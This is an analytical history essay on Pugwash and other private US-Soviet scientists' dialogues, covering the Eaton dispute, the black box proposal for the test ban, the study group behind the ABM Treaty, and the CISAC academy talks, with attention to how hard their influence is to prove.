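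Responsibility for Pugwash's public texts shifted over time from the participants to the organisers. Most participants signed the 1957 statement. The committee prepared the Vienna Declaration, and many of the scientists who endorsed it had never been to a Pugwash meeting. Today the Pugwash Council, which directs the organisation, issues declarations in its own name. This makes it easier for a government adviser to join a closed discussion, since the Council is responsible for the resulting text. But readers can no longer tell whether any particular Russian or American participant agreed with it.

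### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton, who had made his fortune in steel, coal and railways, paid for the first two conferences in full and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that donors put towards American travel to the third. His assistant, Betty Royon, ran the secretariat, and at the second conference she and a colleague processed nearly 1,000 pages of material. In the summer of 1959 the organisers tried to manage without him at a conference in Baden, near Vienna. Rotblat thought it was poorly organised, and within weeks the scientists were back at Eaton's house.

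Eaton also held his own meetings there for educators, diplomats and other intellectuals, and he regarded the scientists' conference as one of a series. He wanted broad public calls for peace from as many kinds of people as possible. The scientists preferred low-key statements on technical questions, when they made statements at all. In September 1959 Eaton asked the committee to immediately endorse Khrushchev's new proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch told him that Pugwash could bring the two sides together only if it showed restraint in public, especially when a statement might seem to support one of them.

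Eaton did not share this restraint. In May 1958 he told an American television audience that their government's surveillance was more extensive than the Gestapo's. In June, a few days after getting a friendly letter from Khrushchev, he released a statement discussing the second Pugwash conference, although the committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. Newspapers often treated his opinions as the scientists' own. As Sachse points out, the committee removed controversy and personal opinion from its statements, so Eaton gave journalists better stories.

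Rabinowitch wrote to Rotblat in May 1959 that if Pugwash only wanted to rouse scientists and the public, it could ignore people who doubted its respectability. But it also wanted to be an indirect channel between governments, and for that purpose "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable".

In May 1960 a summit in Paris collapsed after Khrushchev quarrelled with President Eisenhower. Before flying out, Khrushchev chatted with Eaton and his wife for twenty minutes in front of the cameras at the airport. That July Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Over the summer several American scientists withdrew from a Pugwash conference planned for Moscow, and Rotblat had to postpone it until after the US presidential election.

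The committee held a crisis meeting in London on 10 September. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser, said his colleagues feared "they might be attacked at home". He asked for "as little publicity as possible", but didn't want the conference to look completely secret. This baffled Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group. He had tried to reassure the Americans by telling them how highly his country regarded Pugwash, which only worried them more. But he accepted their conditions. Conferences would stay private until further notice, and at Moscow "no-one must issue any publicity without consulting the Committee". The committee had also decided that Pavlichenko, a KGB man, would take over the secretarial work from Eaton's assistant, Royon, to protect American scientists from accusations of communist sympathies.

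Three days later a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because Washington refused to admit Chinese physicists. The three American committee members answered with a public letter, published in Rabinowitch's *Bulletin* and elsewhere. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided what they discussed, and that he could attend in future only as a guest. The Moscow conference finally opened in late November. Sachse credits Soviet press censorship with helping the organisers contain Eaton there, and reports that most participants from both sides thought the meeting a great success.

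Kraft and Sachse say that in the early 1960s the committee also came to see Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, for different reasons. Russell was putting his energy into street protests against nuclear weapons. Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had refused to give a Senate subcommittee the names of his fellow campaigners. Topchiev asked Pugwash to send Pauling a message of support, but the committee did not think it appropriate, and Wiesner thought Pauling should stay away from Moscow. Publicity explains the committee's view of Szilard less well, since at its first meeting he had argued for the smallest and most private type of conference. But he was also a fierce critic of American nuclear policy and dealt with Khrushchev independently.

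### Suspicion from both sides

Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, threatened Eaton with the Logan Act in 1960 over his tour of Eastern Europe. In May 1961 the subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the Pugwash conferences. Twelve pages were about Eaton, and the next target was Russell, who had publicly attacked the FBI. The scientists who had kept quiet received less attention.

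The British government at first dismissed the conferences as "communist front gatherings", but later changed its mind and asked John Cockcroft, a senior nuclear scientist, to put together a reliable team for Moscow. By 1962 the Foreign Office was backing two conferences in England while trying to influence who went and what they said. This support threatened Pugwash's independence, much as the government's earlier suspicion had.

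Western critics were right that Soviet participants had close ties to their government. Rotblat remembered the leading Soviet scientists as speaking their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy, but historians in Kraft and Sachse's collection found that communist governments chose participants for political reliability, briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards. Both accounts may be partly true. Sachse writes that Pavlichenko's presence affected what Soviet members could say in meetings, but that they could still talk to a trusted colleague on a walk. The Soviet participants' closeness to power was also one of the main reasons to invite them. A Soviet academician could get a message to the Kremlin more easily than Rotblat or Rabinowitch could get one to their own governments, although both men were much freer to criticise those governments.

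China sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan to the first conference but withdrew as its alliance with the Soviet Union broke down. The enlarged committee had three Soviet members and no Chinese ones. Keeping the press out would have done little to reassure China if its main worry was the Soviet Union.

Privacy contributed to some of the suspicion. Rotblat acknowledged in 1960 that people outside Pugwash complained of knowing very little about it, and the scientists' silence left Eaton free to describe the conferences as he liked. When reporters pestered participants at Baden, the organisers replied that the meeting was "Private but not secret!" They sent the proceedings to everyone who had attended a Pugwash conference and to heads of government, including Eisenhower and Khrushchev, but not to the press, so the public could not check what the scientists had discussed.

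Among officials, privacy seems to have reduced suspicion. Wiesner and other advisers close to Kennedy came to Moscow under the new publicity rules, and more government advisers attended the conferences that followed. Sachse concludes that Pugwash became a channel to Washington only because the committee accepted the Americans' conditions. This is hard to prove, because the new Kennedy administration was more open to such contacts anyway. The Senate study came out six months after the Moscow conference, so the new rules had not satisfied Congress. But the study's choice of targets suggests that more public statements would have increased suspicion.

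### Pugwash since the 1960s

Pugwash continued to arrange discreet contacts. In June 1967, a small meeting in Paris produced a proposal to stop the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, and Henry Kissinger helped pass messages between Hanoi and Washington. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, who believed these contacts laid the groundwork for peace negotiations. McNamara later became a frequent participant in Pugwash, so he was not an entirely independent judge.

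Christiansen and Simonen describe a further move towards quiet diplomacy after 2002, when the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino became secretary general. He concentrated on conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia, and Pugwash never published some of the reports from its meetings on them. One long-standing participant recalled that many of the "old guard" were unhappy that East-West arms control had lost priority. Christiansen works for the Pugwash secretariat and Simonen sits on its Council, but they concede that any judgement of what these meetings achieved is quite subjective.

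One Pugwash meeting took place in London in 2008, while official diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme was deadlocked. At dinner in a private room at a hotel, the Israeli ambassador asked for the water jug. An Iranian diplomat replied, "Are you sure? It is heavy water", a joke about one of the Iranian facilities that most worried Israel. Christiansen (2019) tells this story in *Diplomacy Becomes Them* and notes that officials from the two countries could not meet openly. He argues that such occasions suspend mistrust more than they build trust. The two officials took a risk by coming, but they probably relied on Pugwash's discretion at least as much as on each other.

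The organisation now holds large public events as well. In November 2025 it met in Hiroshima to mark eighty years since the atomic bombings. The Japan Times (2025) reported about 190 participants from around 40 countries and regions, while Hiroshima Prefecture put the number at roughly 150. Pugwash's (2025) programme marked some sessions as open, including one in which a retired Russian ambassador and a Harvard researcher were due to speak on the urgency of nuclear reductions. Pugwash also put the plenary presentations online.

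Participants knew from the start that the Hiroshima conference would end with a declaration, since the Japan Times had reported the plan as the meeting opened. Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) warns of growing arsenals and explicit nuclear threats, and condemns recent strikes on nuclear facilities. Its opening lines do not name any government. The heading lists the Pugwash Council as the issuer, but Jiji Press' *Scientists Call for Abolition of N-Weapons* (2025) called it a joint declaration by scientists and scholars from around the globe. Someone who read only the news report could easily assume every participant had agreed to it.

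Pugwash has been much blunter about particular wars. In June 2025 it condemned Israel's attack on Iran the day after it began, and it published two appeals on Gaza that summer. In January 2026 its officers expressed alarm at American strikes on Venezuela, and its leadership later condemned an American and Israeli attack on Iran. Eaton would probably have approved, but Rabinowitch advised avoiding statements that could seem to support one side, and the charter that Pugwash (2026) published in April still gives priority to impartiality. Pugwash could answer that it holds every country to the same rule against attacking others, and that silence about a war also looks like taking sides.

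These statements could make it harder for some people to attend. An Israeli official who wanted to repeat the London dinner would now have to justify dealing with an organisation that has publicly condemned Israel's conduct. But Pugwash has not obviously lost its access to governments. A delegation went to Tehran for talks on the nuclear issue in May 2025, a month before the first statement on Iran, and Pugwash lists events that its secretary general and other officials held in China, Russia and the United States later that year. The later events show that people in those three countries would still meet its representatives, but they do not show how candid anyone was or who declined to come. Comparing who attended its Middle East meetings before and after June 2025 could reveal more, since Pugwash publishes many, but not all, of its participant lists.

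## Did Pugwash discussions change the nuclear treaties?

In December 1967 the Soviet geochemist Alexander Vinogradov reminded a private meeting in Moscow that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was chairing the Soviet side. Five years later he drafted a report to the Academy's leadership listing six agreements he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Matthew Evangelista, 2023) reproduces the list, which includes the partial test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

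Three American and three Soviet scientists signed a joint technical proposal for the test ban treaty. On missile defence, American scientists instead spent years trying to persuade Soviet colleagues in private.

### Sealed stations for a test ban

By 1962 negotiators had argued for four years about how to detect secret underground tests. Seismometers record both underground explosions and earthquakes. An explosion first pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Thousands of kilometres away, background noise can hide that faint first movement. At the Geneva conference of 1958, experts agreed that with enough stations they could identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances and locate them to within about five miles, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. Smaller explosions were harder to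 identify.

Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that might have been nuclear tests, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, after the United States had suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

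The six scientists suggested a way around this at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. Automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", would be placed in the parts of a country where earthquakes were common, with their recording instruments sealed so that the host could not alter the data. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 1963 that an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and the collection of data. No foreign staff would need to live at the stations, which removed much of the opportunity for spying.

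As an invented example, suppose that 100 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union cannot be identified from a distance, and that one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose seven events at random have a 7 per cent chance of visiting the right one. If data from the black boxes show that 70 of the events were earthquakes, only 30 remain in doubt, and three inspections have a 10 per cent chance of finding the test. Better instruments can therefore make up for fewer visits, but with no visits the chance is zero, however good the instruments are.

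Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, offering three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. A proposal by six scientists had become the official Soviet position in about three months. Few ideas from unofficial dialogues have been adopted so clearly. The speed is also a little suspicious, because Soviet delegates rarely made proposals about foreign equipment on Soviet territory without consulting anyone. They may have been testing an idea that officials in Moscow already liked.

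On the day of Khrushchev's letter, a British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that such stations could help with detection but could not identify every event, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). The US government took much the same view. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviet government favoured black boxes to resolve the inspection dispute, while the Americans saw them as a supplement to national detection systems and inspections. Both governments could use the scientists' idea without changing their positions on inspections.

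A private conversation then made the dispute worse. Khrushchev wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer that Kennedy thought had never been made. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that by March 1963 the United States had come down to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not go above three, and the talks were deadlocked.

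In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The black boxes were meant to detect only underground tests, so the proposal cannot explain what the treaty prohibits. Von Hippel points out that moving tests underground effectively ended the fallout that had frightened the public, which may be why Gorbachev's later campaign for a complete ban attracted less support. Soviet officials did not let American scientists set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site until 1986.

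Many historians nevertheless connect Pugwash with the 1963 treaty. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy highlighted this connection when discussing a review of the historians' work, and thought the review made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced politics. Pugwash may also have helped in other ways, such as by giving advisers on both sides practice in discussing verification. But if the black boxes are the evidence of its influence, they show that a joint technical text can reach two heads of government within months and give them something specific to negotiate over. They also show that six scientists could not settle how much risk of cheating Washington would accept or how many foreigners Moscow would admit.

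### How a defence can start an arms race

Anti-ballistic missiles are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s a number of American scientists came to believe, for two reasons, that these defenses would make matters worse, even though a country that can only defend itself seems to most people to threaten nobody.

The first problem with missile defence is that the other side will build more missiles. Two countries might each have 100 missiles and feel safe because all of them could reach their targets in retaliation. If one country builds a defence that can stop half of them, the other needs 200 to retaliate as strongly as before. Its planners can't be sure how well the defence works, so they assume it can stop three-quarters and build 400. The country with the defence then sees 400 missiles pointed at it and wonders whether its rival is planning an attack. Both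 countries have spent a great deal of money, and neither is safer.

The second reason is that, in a crisis, missile defences can give each side a reason to fire first. Suppose each side has 200 missiles and a defence that can stop 50. Against a full attack, the defence hardly matters. But if one side attacks first and destroys 160 of the other's missiles on the ground, its defence can stop the 40 left for retaliation. Each side also knows that the other has the same reason to fire first.

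These numbers are made up, but the American George Rathjens gave a real example at the 1967 meeting where Vinogradov complained. He told the Soviet participants that the United States was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defences. According to the record, he added, "Perhaps we were overreacting", but said it was happening.

### Paul Doty's study group

In 1964 the American engineer Jack Ruina told Soviet scientists that both countries should ban missile defences. Millionshchikov later recalled that the Soviet side had not thought it necessary to analyse the proposal, because limiting defensive weapons without limiting offensive ones made no sense to them. Memories of the Second World War were too vivid for him to put such an idea to the Soviet public.

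The Americans needed more time with the same people than a large annual conference allowed. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the idea of a separate US-Soviet study group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The group was slow to start. Evangelista writes in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the State Department at one stage forbade members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

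Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, took over the American side in 1963 and got money from the Ford Foundation. Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. The group was officially the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but its members usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Its first joint meeting lasted two weeks in June 1964, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and was off the record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide, *RG XXI-B*. Missile defence was on the agenda. Two American scientists who met the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation before and after that year's informal meetings thought the meetings had made him much more sympathetic to their argument.

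Official persuasion was not going well either. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin was indignant at the suggestion that a country should not protect its people. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" defence, mainly against China.

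Doty's group went to Moscow that December, and its confidential record of the talks is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Seven Americans met ten Soviet participants, while several other Soviets sat at the back and never spoke. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser just over a year later and helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty.

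The Soviet side had proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin", whereas in 1964 it had refused to analyse the question. But the record suggests that the Soviet participants had not accepted the American argument. Alexander Shchukin, a specialist in electronics, repeated at length his argument that improving defences was perfectly moral. When Doty asked whether defences would make small nuclear arsenals untrustworthy and so block disarmament, Lev Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defences, and that perhaps those who had introduced the distinction should have thought about this.

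The Soviets were much happier when Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, presented a paper that treated offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet officials had long demanded. Shchukin called this new and hopeful. Millionshchikov said that he had noticed "a certain shift" in his American colleagues' views and was very satisfied with it. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty alongside an agreement on offensive missiles. That package looks more like the one discussed in Moscow than the ban on defences that Ruina had proposed in 1964, so the Soviets may have done some of the persuading.

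The participants also ran into practical problems that negotiators would have to solve later. Nobody knew how to compare a defensive missile with an offensive one. Shchukin objected that a thin defence, if defined as one that didn't affect the balance between the two, would be a "cobweb", useless against any attack. Wiesner thought counting launchers was the only feasible method, although it would treat a missile with one warhead as equal to a missile with several. Americans had evidently learned something from the test ban, since his paper mentioned that they had moved away from plans that required inspections because the Soviet Union did not like them.

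Even in private, the Soviet scientists were less open than the Americans. Rathjens pleaded for information about the purpose of Soviet forces, and asked about a line of defences near Tallinn and about missiles designed to fly in orbit. The Soviet scientists did not tell him. Asked how to keep defences thin, Millionshchikov replied that "our information is also too thin". He may not have known the answers, and the silent audience can't have encouraged him to guess. The meeting is weak evidence of trust because the Soviet scientists disclosed so little. Kapitsa, however, observed at the end that neither side had felt the need to compliment the other, and he took this as proof that they were friends.

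Vietnam took up all of the second day and part of the third. Before the Americans left, Millionshchikov asked everyone not to release anything to the press and to describe the visit as purely scientific. He said it was too early to take the questions to governments. If he recommended these ideas to a Soviet leader, he said, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to face questions he couldn't answer. Doty and Millionshchikov later agreed on a list of eleven questions for further study, starting with whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defences. So this group also wrote a joint text, but it contained only questions and was for the group's own use.

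### The case that scientists changed Soviet policy

Official talks on strategic weapons began in November 1969. They led to a treaty in May 1972 that allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Evangelista has made the most detailed case that Pugwash mattered, chiefly in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. He argues that the Soviet participants did not at first accept that both countries should remain vulnerable to retaliation, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. These Soviet scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and the few others who decided arms control policy. Officials also watched the discussions directly. At a 1967 Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for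 limiting defences, a Soviet military official argued against him, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. By the time of the negotiations, the Soviet government was using the American scientists' reasoning in public and in private. Evangelista finds no other consideration that would have been enough for the leadership to accept strict limits.

Kubbig goes further, crediting Pugwash and the study group with laying much of the intellectual and political foundation for the 1972 agreements. He writes that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" on missile defence, but acknowledges that the sources also show the limitations of Pugwash. Von Hippel names Artsimovich and Millionshchikov as the two scientists who helped change their government's position. His only source for this is a 1984 footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat on the American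 delegation to the official talks. Garthoff was well placed to know what Soviet negotiators said, but much less well placed to know who had advised Brezhnev.

In 2022 a researcher studying whether donors should fund unofficial diplomacy reviewed this evidence, most of it from Evangelista's book, in a case study. The researcher split the story into six claims and rated the support for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for the rating |
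|---|---|---|
| The dialogue produced new policy ideas | None | The Americans had developed their argument at home |
| It changed what participants wanted | Strong | Accounts of the Soviet delegation head's change of mind in 1964 |
| They would not have changed otherwise | Weak | There were few other contacts, but some Soviets reached the same view by reading |
| They passed ideas on and changed policy | Weak | They had excellent access, but almost no record of their advice survives |
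| It shared information and built relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Governments did not use it to exchange their plans, but the scientists came to trust one another |
| It advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak | The treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race |

The second rating seems generous. It rests mainly on two Americans' reports that one important man changed his mind, and the sources differ on his views. The December 1967 record shows Soviet scientists taking the subject seriously but still rejecting the American position of 1964. They may have been more sympathetic than they could admit in front of officials. The Americans may also have overestimated how far they had persuaded him, since he was polite and they wanted to succeed.

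The strong rating for relationships needs qualifying, as the researcher also notes. Trust between scientists probably did not spread to officials, and there is no sign that it made either government more confident that the other would keep an agreement. The friendships mattered because they gave the Americans repeated chances to explain an unfamiliar argument and made it easier for Soviet listeners to believe it was not a trick.

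### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders had several reasons unrelated to Pugwash to limit missile defences. Defences were expensive, and Khrushchev had complained in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them". Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals among the conditions that made cooperation possible. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington.

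The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet missile defences did not work very well. If technical advisers had told Soviet leaders that an effective system was impossible, the leaders would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to a treaty. Brezhnev could have signed it without believing that defences were dangerous, and his negotiators could have used the Americans' language only because the Americans liked hearing it.

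The 2022 researcher thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. In one, the advisers were all pessimistic about defences and the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. In the other, enough optimism remained that the scientists' warnings were crucial. If Pugwash could have been decisive only in the second case, the chance that it was is at most about 50 per cent. The real figure must be lower, because the Soviet scientists might not have delivered the warnings, or American officials who made the same argument might have convinced the leaders. The researcher nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which sounds more confident than those odds justify.

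American officials argued for limiting missile defenses at Glassboro and again during the negotiations. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union when it negotiated the treaty. The researcher thinks it possible, though unlikely, that Moscow would have accepted tight limits in this bargaining even if its own scientists had never raised them.

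Soviet military thinking also changed during the 1960s, away from plans to strike first when an American attack seemed imminent and towards making sure that Soviet forces could retaliate. A country that plans to retaliate has much more reason to worry about the other side's defences. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy, argued for this kind of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. He knew the Pugwash scientists well and gave Doty's group lunch on the last day of its 1967 visit. But much of the pressure for the change came from the armed forces, which had little to do with Pugwash.

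A resemblance between the scientists' discussions and the treaty also does not show whether the discussions influenced it. One of the eleven questions was whether to treat defences around cities separately from defences around missile sites, and the treaty allows one of each. That could reflect the study group's work, but it also suited what the two countries were building, since the Soviet Union had a system around Moscow and the United States was working on one to protect its missiles.

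### Why influence is so hard to prove

Almost everything that would show whether Artsimovich or Millionshchikov changed Brezhnev's mind happened in conversation. Soviet leaders kept their deliberations secret, and there is very little evidence of scientists appealing to them directly. Evangelista gained access to the archives of the Academy, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee, which few people had used for this purpose. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes from a conversation with him, reports that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. The lack of documents does not count heavily against him, since private advice rarely leaves any.

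The surviving documents and memories get more weight than they deserve. Millionshchikov's 1972 report is a Soviet source, written soon after the event by a participant. But Evangelista notes that it was also an attempt to justify continued state support, so Millionshchikov was unlikely to list the treaties that Pugwash had failed to affect. Vinogradov's 1967 complaint was also meant to persuade, since he was urging his colleagues to be more persistent. He cited the complete test ban and the non-proliferation treaty as failures, but governments signed the non-proliferation treaty a few months later, and it appears on Millionshchikov's list.

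Kraft and Sachse also point out that the relevant papers are usually in national archives, and that historians still have only a partial picture of how Pugwash worked across borders. An American file may contain an excellent account of what Doty told Millionshchikov, but any record of what Millionshchikov told Keldysh would be in Moscow. Historians can therefore trace an idea until it reaches the Soviet government much better than they can trace it afterwards.

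Researchers also picked this case because it looked like a success. A successful case can show how an unofficial dialogue might work and how much one could achieve at best, but it is a poor guide to what dialogues usually achieve. If twenty groups of scientists advise their governments and one government later does what its scientists recommended, a study of that group will find meetings, friendships and good access, but the other nineteen groups may have had these too. A fairer test would compare the ABM case with subjects that the same scientists discussed just as intensively without getting a treaty, such as a complete test ban.

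The two cases support different conclusions. The missile defence talks are fairly good evidence that repeated private meetings can get influential people to take seriously an argument they had dismissed, and can make the people presenting it adjust their position. On present evidence, there is at most an even chance that the Soviet scientists then changed their leaders' decision. The black box proposal is much easier to trace because it was specific and public enough for Khrushchev to offer it to Kennedy by name, but the treaty the two governments signed did not need it.

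## What did closed academy talks and public joint experiments each achieve?

During the 1980s, confidential talks and open experiments between Soviet and American scientists dealt with some of the same questions, and a few people took part in both. In April 1986, scientists from the two countries met privately in Washington and discussed, among other topics, whether inspectors could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested this on a Soviet warship with a live warhead aboard and published their measurements.

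### The academies' private channel

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, mainly to talk to a similar group from the Soviet Academy. Its sixteen members had first-hand experience of the subject. By 1988 they included Lew Allen, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, and Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. According to Richard Garwin, another member, people served longer terms than on the academy's other standing committees so that they could build trust with their counterparts (reported in Lowenthal 2011, *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security*).

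The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired CISAC from the mid-1980s, described its rules to a Chinese audience in 1988. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) quotes him as saying that the meetings had no official status, but that the committee kept American officials "fully informed" about its plans and discussions. The two sides had agreed to issue no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. Private foundations and the academy's savings paid for the work. Panofsky contrasted CISAC with Pugwash, which he thought also had a public relations purpose, and said that CISAC's discussions "must not influence public opinion".

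The Soviet leadership kept tight control over its side of the talks. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces a top-secret decision of 16 December 1980, in which five secretaries of the Communist Party's Central Committee voted to allow preliminary talks. They told the Soviet Academy to clear its delegates' names and instructions with the foreign ministry and the party's science department, then submit them to the Central Committee for approval. The Academy had assured the party that the Americans wanted to send recommendations to governments "without giving them excessive publicity".

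The two groups first met in June 1981 and had held about 30 further meetings by 2004. William Perry, who later became US defense secretary, recalled that for years the Soviet participants followed a script from the Kremlin. At a meeting in about 1987, he heard them disagree with one another for the first time, and they disagreed more among themselves than with the Americans. This persuaded him that the Cold War was ending. If he remembered correctly, confidentiality alone had not made the Soviet scientists candid, since the same confidentiality rules had applied throughout.

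The talks may have affected policy before then. In early 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Garwin and others at a CISAC meeting. That August the Soviet Union stopped testing such weapons and proposed a treaty at the United Nations. Von Hippel believes the discussions helped persuade Moscow to stop testing, and that the draft treaty drew substantially on a model treaty that Garwin and the physicist Kurt Gottfried had written with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The second claim is easier to check, by comparing the two texts.

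### The suspension over Sakharov

CISAC started work while its parent academy was boycotting the Soviet Academy. In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. The following month the American academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Some of the three apparently wanted a tougher measure, such as a one-year suspension. The first meeting affected was a conference on lasers in Arizona, with 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists invited. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience.

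The suspension lasted until 1985, but the council exempted the arms control talks because it thought them too important to stop. So the academy refused to hold a joint meeting on experimental psychology while privately discussing nuclear war with the same institution. The exemption can be defended, since preventing a nuclear war was not really a favour to the Soviet government. But the boycott affected psychologists and laser physicists who had nothing to do with Sakharov's exile, while talks that the party leadership had personally approved continued.

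Some American scientists wanted to go further. In 1980 the microbiologist David Apirion spent a night in a Soviet jail after openly visiting people who had been denied permission to emigrate. Apirion, who never took part in the exchanges again, asked colleagues, "Should we sacrifice our principles and dignity to the Moloch of scientific progress?" (Doel, 2025, *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*).

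The boycott also hurt dissidents. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that by 1985 the council's contacts had withered so much that it could not realistically hope to get the Soviet Academy to intervene in human rights cases. After considerable debate, the council resumed broad cooperation while Sakharov was still in exile. Doel observes that people who want to cut ties have won the argument since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as they had not in the 1970s and 1980s.

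### The "privileged" minutes of April 1986

The National Academy of Sciences (1986) marked its summary of the Washington meeting "PRIVILEGED". Panofsky and Roald Sagdeev led the two delegations and had combined their suggestions into a five-item agenda: biological weapons, missile defence, military forces in Europe, the verification of new kinds of weapons, and the halving of nuclear arsenals.

The discussion of cruise missiles shows how private talks can reveal more than an official position. The official position was to ban only nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet specialist on military policy, said that even on-site inspectors would struggle to tell these from conventional ones, and that inspection would need more people than any budget could cover. He also admitted that he did not know how the negotiators in Geneva were handling the problem. When Panofsky pressed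 him, he said he personally would ban all cruise missiles, even though both sides would lose promising conventional weapons.

Kokoshin took no great risk, because he connected his idea to a disarmament proposal Gorbachev had made in January. But he had in effect told the Americans that one of the Soviet Union's own aims might be impossible to verify, which a Soviet negotiator would have had good reason to keep quiet. The exchange also suggests that the change Perry noticed in 1987 had begun at least a year earlier.

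On chemical weapons, a Soviet participant named Ustinov mostly defended the official line. He said the negotiators had only small details left to settle. His optimism surprised Spurgeon Keeny, a former American negotiator. Paul Doty, who had led the earlier US-Soviet study group, saw no way to verify that a country had no hidden stockpiles. He compared the negotiators to people crossing a stream on rocks, where the last step to the shore looked short to the Soviets and long to the Americans. Nobody changed anyone's mind, but both sides learned that they disagreed about how close they were to a treaty.

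They also tried out ideas that would have looked strange in a joint statement. Keeny wondered whether both countries should give up their protective equipment against chemical weapons to show they were serious. Sagdeev found this interesting, but Doty objected that the same equipment protected people against nuclear fallout. Garwin replied that the suits were very different. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued that a treaty that left some room for cheating might still increase confidence, and Sagdeev joked that Soviet alcohol policy worked in much the same way.

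It is unclear who received the minutes. Lederberg kept eight pages, which have no distribution list. The US National Library of Medicine now provides them online as *Excerpts from the Minutes of the Meeting between CISAC and the Academy* (1986), by Lynn Rusten, who worked for the committee. The US government probably received some account of the meeting, since Panofsky said that the committee kept officials fully informed. The Soviet delegation answered to its own superiors. The public could not read any of the minutes at the time.

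### Panofsky and China's weapons scientists

By 1988 Panofsky wanted a similar dialogue with China, which had largely stayed out of nuclear arms control. Chinese physicists already trusted him because he was the government's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing. On 23 May he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American in the room was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes.

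The Chinese participants first asked who paid for CISAC. China had no comparable private body, and one speaker wondered whether scientists who took government money for the talks would still count as independent. Panofsky replied that he was used to this imbalance from his Soviet meetings. He freely criticised American nuclear doctrine that day, but none of his hosts directly questioned Chinese policy.

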